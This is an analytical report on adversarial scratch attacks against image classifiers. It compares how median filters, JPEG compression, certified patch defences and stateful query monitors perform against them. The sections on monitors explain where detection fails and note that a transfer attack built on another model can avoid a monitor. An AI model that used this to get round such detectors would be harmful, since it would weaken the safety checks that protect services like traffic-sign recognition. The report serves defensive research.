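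The laser beam is the closest of these to a scratch, and its low rating suggests that a bright straight line on a sign looks out of place. But the comparison is loose, because the laser attack altered about 27% of the picture, while three scratches cover less than 1%. The raters also saw a real sign in every group and had no time limit. They were judging realism, and a sign can look odd without making anyone suspect an attack.

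People accept some visible changes because they can explain them as something familiar. *Query-Efficient Video Adversarial Attack with Stylized Logo on Service Computing* (2024) fooled video classifiers with a clearly visible logo. On one of its two datasets, viewers gave the second-highest naturalness score to a larger share of the altered videos than of the clean ones. In *Is It Real?* (2026), which tested attacks on users of mixed-reality headsets, people noticed the disruptive attacks but blamed them on system bugs. People might similarly dismiss scratches as graffiti, but this is a guess.

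A mark must also leave the picture's meaning intact. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested this separately from whether the image looked inconspicuous, by asking 121 people whether an image contained a real sign of a given type. One attack was meant to produce images that only a machine would recognize as a stop sign. When those images included the word "STOP", 68% of the people also saw a stop sign, so the machine was arguably right.

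Scratches, by contrast, should leave people still able to read the original sign, and some of the doodles don't. Nara and Matsui limited the doodles' area because, as they point out, nobody would be surprised if a very large doodle fooled a classifier. They didn't measure how often people could still name the object.

### Why a median filter removes a thin line

A 3 × 3 median filter replaces each pixel value with the median of the nine values in the square around it, separately for red, green and blue. When a straight scratch one pixel wide runs through the middle of that square, it fills three of the nine positions. If the scratch has a red value of 1 and the background is mid-grey, the nine red values in order might be

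0.48, 0.49, 0.49, 0.50, **0.51**, 0.52, 1, 1, 1.

The fifth value, 0.51, comes from the background, so the scratch disappears. An averaging filter would give 0.67 and leave a reddish smear.

The scratch survives wherever it fills at least five of the nine positions in the filter's window. Where a horizontal and a vertical scratch of the same colour cross, the filter leaves a block of that colour three pixels across. A line at 45 degrees also survives if the program fills in a corner pixel at every step, because the resulting staircase fills five positions all along its length.

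A straight line two pixels wide fills six of the nine positions in a 3 × 3 window centered on any of its pixels, so it passes through the filter unchanged. A 5 × 5 filter would remove the line, which fills only 10 of its 25 positions, but would also erase more of the picture's detail. Neither scratch study tested wider lines. Giulivi and colleagues acknowledge that their filters may not work against extended versions of the attack.

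### Why JPEG compression keeps it

JPEG compression discards detail that people hardly notice. According to *Local Gradients Smoothing* (Naseer, Khan and Porikli, 2018), the compression program first separates brightness from colour and stores the colour at lower resolution. It then represents each block of 8 by 8 values as a mixture of wave patterns, divides the strength of each pattern by a constant, and rounds the result to a whole number.

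Rounding removes weak patterns and keeps strong ones. In a mid-grey block, a black vertical line one pixel wide changes the brightness by 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the strongest wave pattern it creates has a strength of about 178. If the constant is 20, then 178/20 = 8.9, which rounds to 9, and the decoder restores a strength of 180. If a faint line changes the brightness by only 2, its strongest pattern has a strength of 2.8. Since 2.8/20 rounds to zero, rounding removes that pattern.

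JPEG compression works poorly against saturated scratches. It stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness, so it blurs the scratches' colour but keeps most of their contrast in brightness.

### Two filter studies that disagree

Both teams studying scratch attacks applied filters to successful adversarial images and measured the recovery rate, the share that ResNet-50 classified correctly after filtering. All the scratches in this table had legal colours.

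| Filter | ImageNet, 2020 | ImageNet, 2022 | CIFAR-10, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 3 × 3 | 100% | 77.1% | 47.56% |
| JPEG, quality 85 | 0% | 41.4% | 30.4% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 0% | 39.0% | 36.58% |
| JPEG, quality 95 | 0% | 32.6% | 34.14% |
| JPEG, quality 99 | 0% | 25.7% | 24.3% |

Median filtering did best in every column, as the arithmetic would suggest. But the two ImageNet columns differ so much that at least one must be a poor indicator of how well filters work in general.

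A small sample could explain the conflict, but only if Jere and colleagues filtered far fewer than 70 images. They attacked 100 ImageNet photographs, and their attack with two curves succeeded on 70% of them, which would leave about 70 to filter, but they don't say how many they used. Giulivi and colleagues had 979 adversarial images. If JPEG at quality 85 really recovered 41.4% of images, recovering none of 70 by chance would be practically impossible.

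The 100% figure also suggests a small sample. In the 2020 study, median filtering lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on clean ImageNet images from 76.13% to 71.97%, so the network misclassifies at least 5.5% of the images it normally gets right once they are filtered, even without a scratch. If filtering caused errors on scratched images at the same rate, the chance that all of 70 images would survive the filter would be about 2%, compared with 57% for ten images. The CIFAR-10 figures also hint at small samples, since all five match whole numbers of images out of 82, although the researchers had attacked 1,000.

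Another possible cause is the point at which the attacks stopped. The 2022 attack minimises the correct class's lead and stops at the first misclassification, so the correct class is probably a close second in many of its images. Almost any disturbance could then restore the right label, which would explain why even JPEG at quality 99, which barely alters an image, recovered a quarter of the images.

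The 2020 ImageNet attack instead pushed the classifier towards equal scores for all 1,000 classes. A slight disturbance might then change which class comes first, but would rarely bring back the correct one. This explanation is an inference that neither team tested. It would explain the difference in JPEG results better than the difference in median-filter results. The median-filter difference might come from how the two programs drew their lines, or from the third scratch in the 2022 attack, which creates more crossings.

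On CIFAR-10, the median filter recovered fewer than half of the images. Scratches cover 4% to 7% of these small images, so they are more likely to cross or bend sharply. The filter also removes much of what the network needs, cutting accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 93.91% to 80.00%, while JPEG at quality 99 cut it to 93.72%.

The defenses reduced accuracy on unattacked images less on ImageNet. In the 2022 study, median filtering lowered it from 76.7% to 73.0%, and JPEG compression to between 74.4% and 76.1%, depending on quality. Giulivi and colleagues consider the 3.7-point loss from median filtering justified by the recovery rate, but that depends on how common attacks are. The filter prevents about 75 errors for every 100 correctly classified images that someone attacks, and causes about four for every 100 other images. If all errors are equally bad, it is worth using only when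 more than about 5% of images are attacked. It might be worth using at a much lower attack rate in a service where a single successful attack could cause an accident.

JPEG compression worked far better against network-domain scratches, recovering 76% to 82% of them across both datasets. Much of that is probably due to clipping, since saving an image as a JPEG also clips its pixel values.

Both teams applied the filters only after the attack had ended. If a service filtered every image before classifying it, the attacker could learn from the scores which marks survive the filter, and the search would favour those marks. The recovery rates in the table are therefore probably higher than a service would achieve against such an attacker.

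### The same defences against pixels, patches and wider marks

Scattered pixels should be even easier to filter out than scratches, because an isolated pixel fills only one of the nine positions in a 3 × 3 window. If an attack changes 400 random pixels in a 224 by 224 image, the chance that at least one such window contains five of them is about 1 in 5,000.

Patches are much wider than a median filter's window, so the filter can't erase them, but it can still spoil the fine pattern inside. Naseer and colleagues tested this on Inception-v3 with all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The attacker had full access to the network and used noise squares like those of Karmon and colleagues, covering about 2% of the image.

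| Defence | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy with the noise square |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.61% | 11.00% |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 74.35% | 18.14% |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 70.04% | 45.00% |
| Median, 3 × 3 | 70.59% | 63.90% |
| Local gradients smoothing | 71.05% | 70.90% |

Mild JPEG compression hardly helped against these attacks, which continued until the network was 99% confident in a wrong answer or 1,000 steps had passed. Many of the images were therefore probably far from the correct label. This fits the idea that the 2022 scratches were easy to undo because that attack stopped early, though the two attacks differ in many other ways.

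The median filter probably worked well here because this kind of noise usually fails when moved by one pixel. The same filter restored accuracy to only 49.1% against a larger patch that covered 10% of the image and was built to work at different angles and positions.

Naseer and colleagues propose local gradients smoothing, which detects areas with many abrupt changes. It measures how sharply neighbouring pixels differ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and averages this over blocks of 15 by 15 pixels. In blocks where the average exceeds 0.1, it darkens each pixel in proportion to how sharply the image changes at that point.

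A thin scratch would only just trigger the method. A straight line through a block creates sharp changes at about 30 of its 225 pixels, so the block's average edge strength would be about 0.13 if the scratch has the strongest edges in the picture. The method would then turn the scratch and some of the pixels beside it black. Nara and Matsui fooled classifiers with black lines, so this might replace one adversarial mark with another. The estimate needs testing, because Naseer and colleagues developed the method for patches.

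More recent work confirms that median filters struggle with wide marks. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) used infrared light, which people can't see but many cameras record, to project patterns of small squares onto traffic signs. In digital tests, the pattern could cover up to three-quarters of the picture. A median filter reduced the attack's success rate from 95.16% to 61.77%, and training on adversarial examples reduced it to 62.89%.

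Their own detector uses a general-purpose model that outlines objects to count the separate shapes in an image, and raises an alarm if there are too many. In photographs from a stationary camera, with a threshold of 22 shapes, it missed about 2% of the attacks. Video from a moving car needed a threshold of nine, and the detector missed 25.3%. Three scratches add far fewer shapes than a pattern of up to 192 squares, so this detector would probably miss them.

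Defences that rebuild the whole image don't depend on the shape of the mark. Irshad and colleagues tried two of them on their simulated wear and tear. One redrew each sign with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. On the larger of two test sets, this raised accuracy on attacked signs from 3.48% to 52.48% and lowered it on clean signs from 96.2% to 91.72%. On the other set, it raised accuracy on attacked signs from 0.33% to 48.54% but lowered it on clean signs by 13 points. A thin line might be easier to paint over than the wear and tear, which covers about a third of the sign.

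### Why a patch guarantee doesn't cover a curve

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no patch of a given size, such as 5 by 5 pixels, can change the classifier's answer on a particular image. For images where the proof works, it covers any pattern an attacker could put in the patch and any position, so it also protects against patches that haven't been invented yet.

Jere and colleagues used an existing method of this kind to train a small network on CIFAR-10. The network classified 36.9% of test images correctly, and 21.9% of all test images were proven safe from a 5 × 5 patch. Up to 41% of the correctly classified images could therefore have been vulnerable to such a patch. The scratch attack succeeded on 2.2% of 1,000 images when the researchers confined the scratches to a 5 × 5 square, and on 34% when the scratches could go anywhere.

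The proof assumes that everything outside one 5 by 5 square is unchanged, so a horizontal curve six pixels long breaks that assumption. Enlarging the square doesn't solve the problem, because the proof would then have to hold for anything that could fill it, including a clear photograph of a different object. A diagonal scratch of 133 pixels in a 224 by 224 image needs a 133 by 133 square, which is 35% of the picture. Three scratches in different places might need a square as large as the whole image.

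The certified network's other problem was low accuracy. If every image that survived the unrestricted attack kept its correct label, the network would have been right on only about 24% of all images. By the same calculation, the ordinary ResNet-50 would have been right on about 32% after an attack with one curve. Jere and colleagues call certified defences suitable against their attack, but note that the method didn't scale to ImageNet networks at the time.

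PatchCleanser, a later certified defence, masks different parts of the image and checks whether the label changes. The label of a natural photograph usually stays the same, while that of an adversarial image tends to change when the mask hides the patch. Zimmer and colleagues explain that this doesn't suit their infrared patterns because the mask has to be larger than the patch, and their patterns can cover the whole sign. They add that masking part of a speed limit sign can hide the digits that distinguish it from other signs. PatchCleanser would have both problems with long scratches on a sign.

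### How monitors flag runs of similar queries

A service can also look for the series of queries used to find a scratch, since few ordinary users submit dozens of nearly identical pictures in a row. Every trial image in a black-box attack starts from the same photograph. Two trials with three scratches each differ in at most 798 of 50,176 pixels, or less than 2%.

Comparing every new image with all earlier ones pixel by pixel would take too long. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes how monitors use short codes instead. One system, Blacklight, cuts each image into short runs of pixels, turns each run into a code, and flags an image if many of its codes match those of an earlier query. For example, if each run contained 20 pixels, a 224 by 224 image would have about 2,500 runs. Two trials from the same scratch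 attack would differ in at most 798 of them, so at least two-thirds of the codes would match.

Checking only for similar queries causes false alarms, because a security camera also submits many nearly identical pictures. Lee and colleagues therefore add a second test for patterns in the scores over time. An attacker should leave such a pattern, because each new query is chosen using earlier scores. Lee and colleagues expect ordinary camera frames not to produce one, but that is debatable, since a car slowly approaching a camera could also make the scores drift.

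Their system keeps the details of the image comparison random and secret, and applies the second test only to groups of similar queries. It detected up to 100% of attack sequences, with false alarms on at most 6% of harmless ones. They report 97% and 42% for other leading monitors. At a 6% false alarm rate, if one sequence in 1,000 is an attack, about 60 out of every 61 alarms would be false, so a service could hardly ban users based on an alarm alone.

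The attacks in these results include SimBA and Square Attack, but not scratches. Scratches may be harder to catch because they often take few queries. The median successful attack took 27 queries on ImageNet and six on traffic signs, whereas attacks that use only the predicted labels can take tens of thousands. A monitor could flag the second near-identical image, but it would also flag anyone who uploads the same photograph twice. If it flagged only after 27 queries, about 49% of the ImageNet attacks would already have succeeded.

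Short attacks also give the second test little data. With six data points, an ordinary correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. With 27 points, the threshold drops to 0.38. The first batch of scratches in a typical search is random, so those queries don't depend on earlier scores. Attacks on difficult images are easier to notice because they can run for thousands of queries and leave a long record.

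An attacker can evade a query monitor by designing the mark on a different model instead of querying the service, but the mark may then fail on the target, as most of the hand-copied doodles did on a second network.
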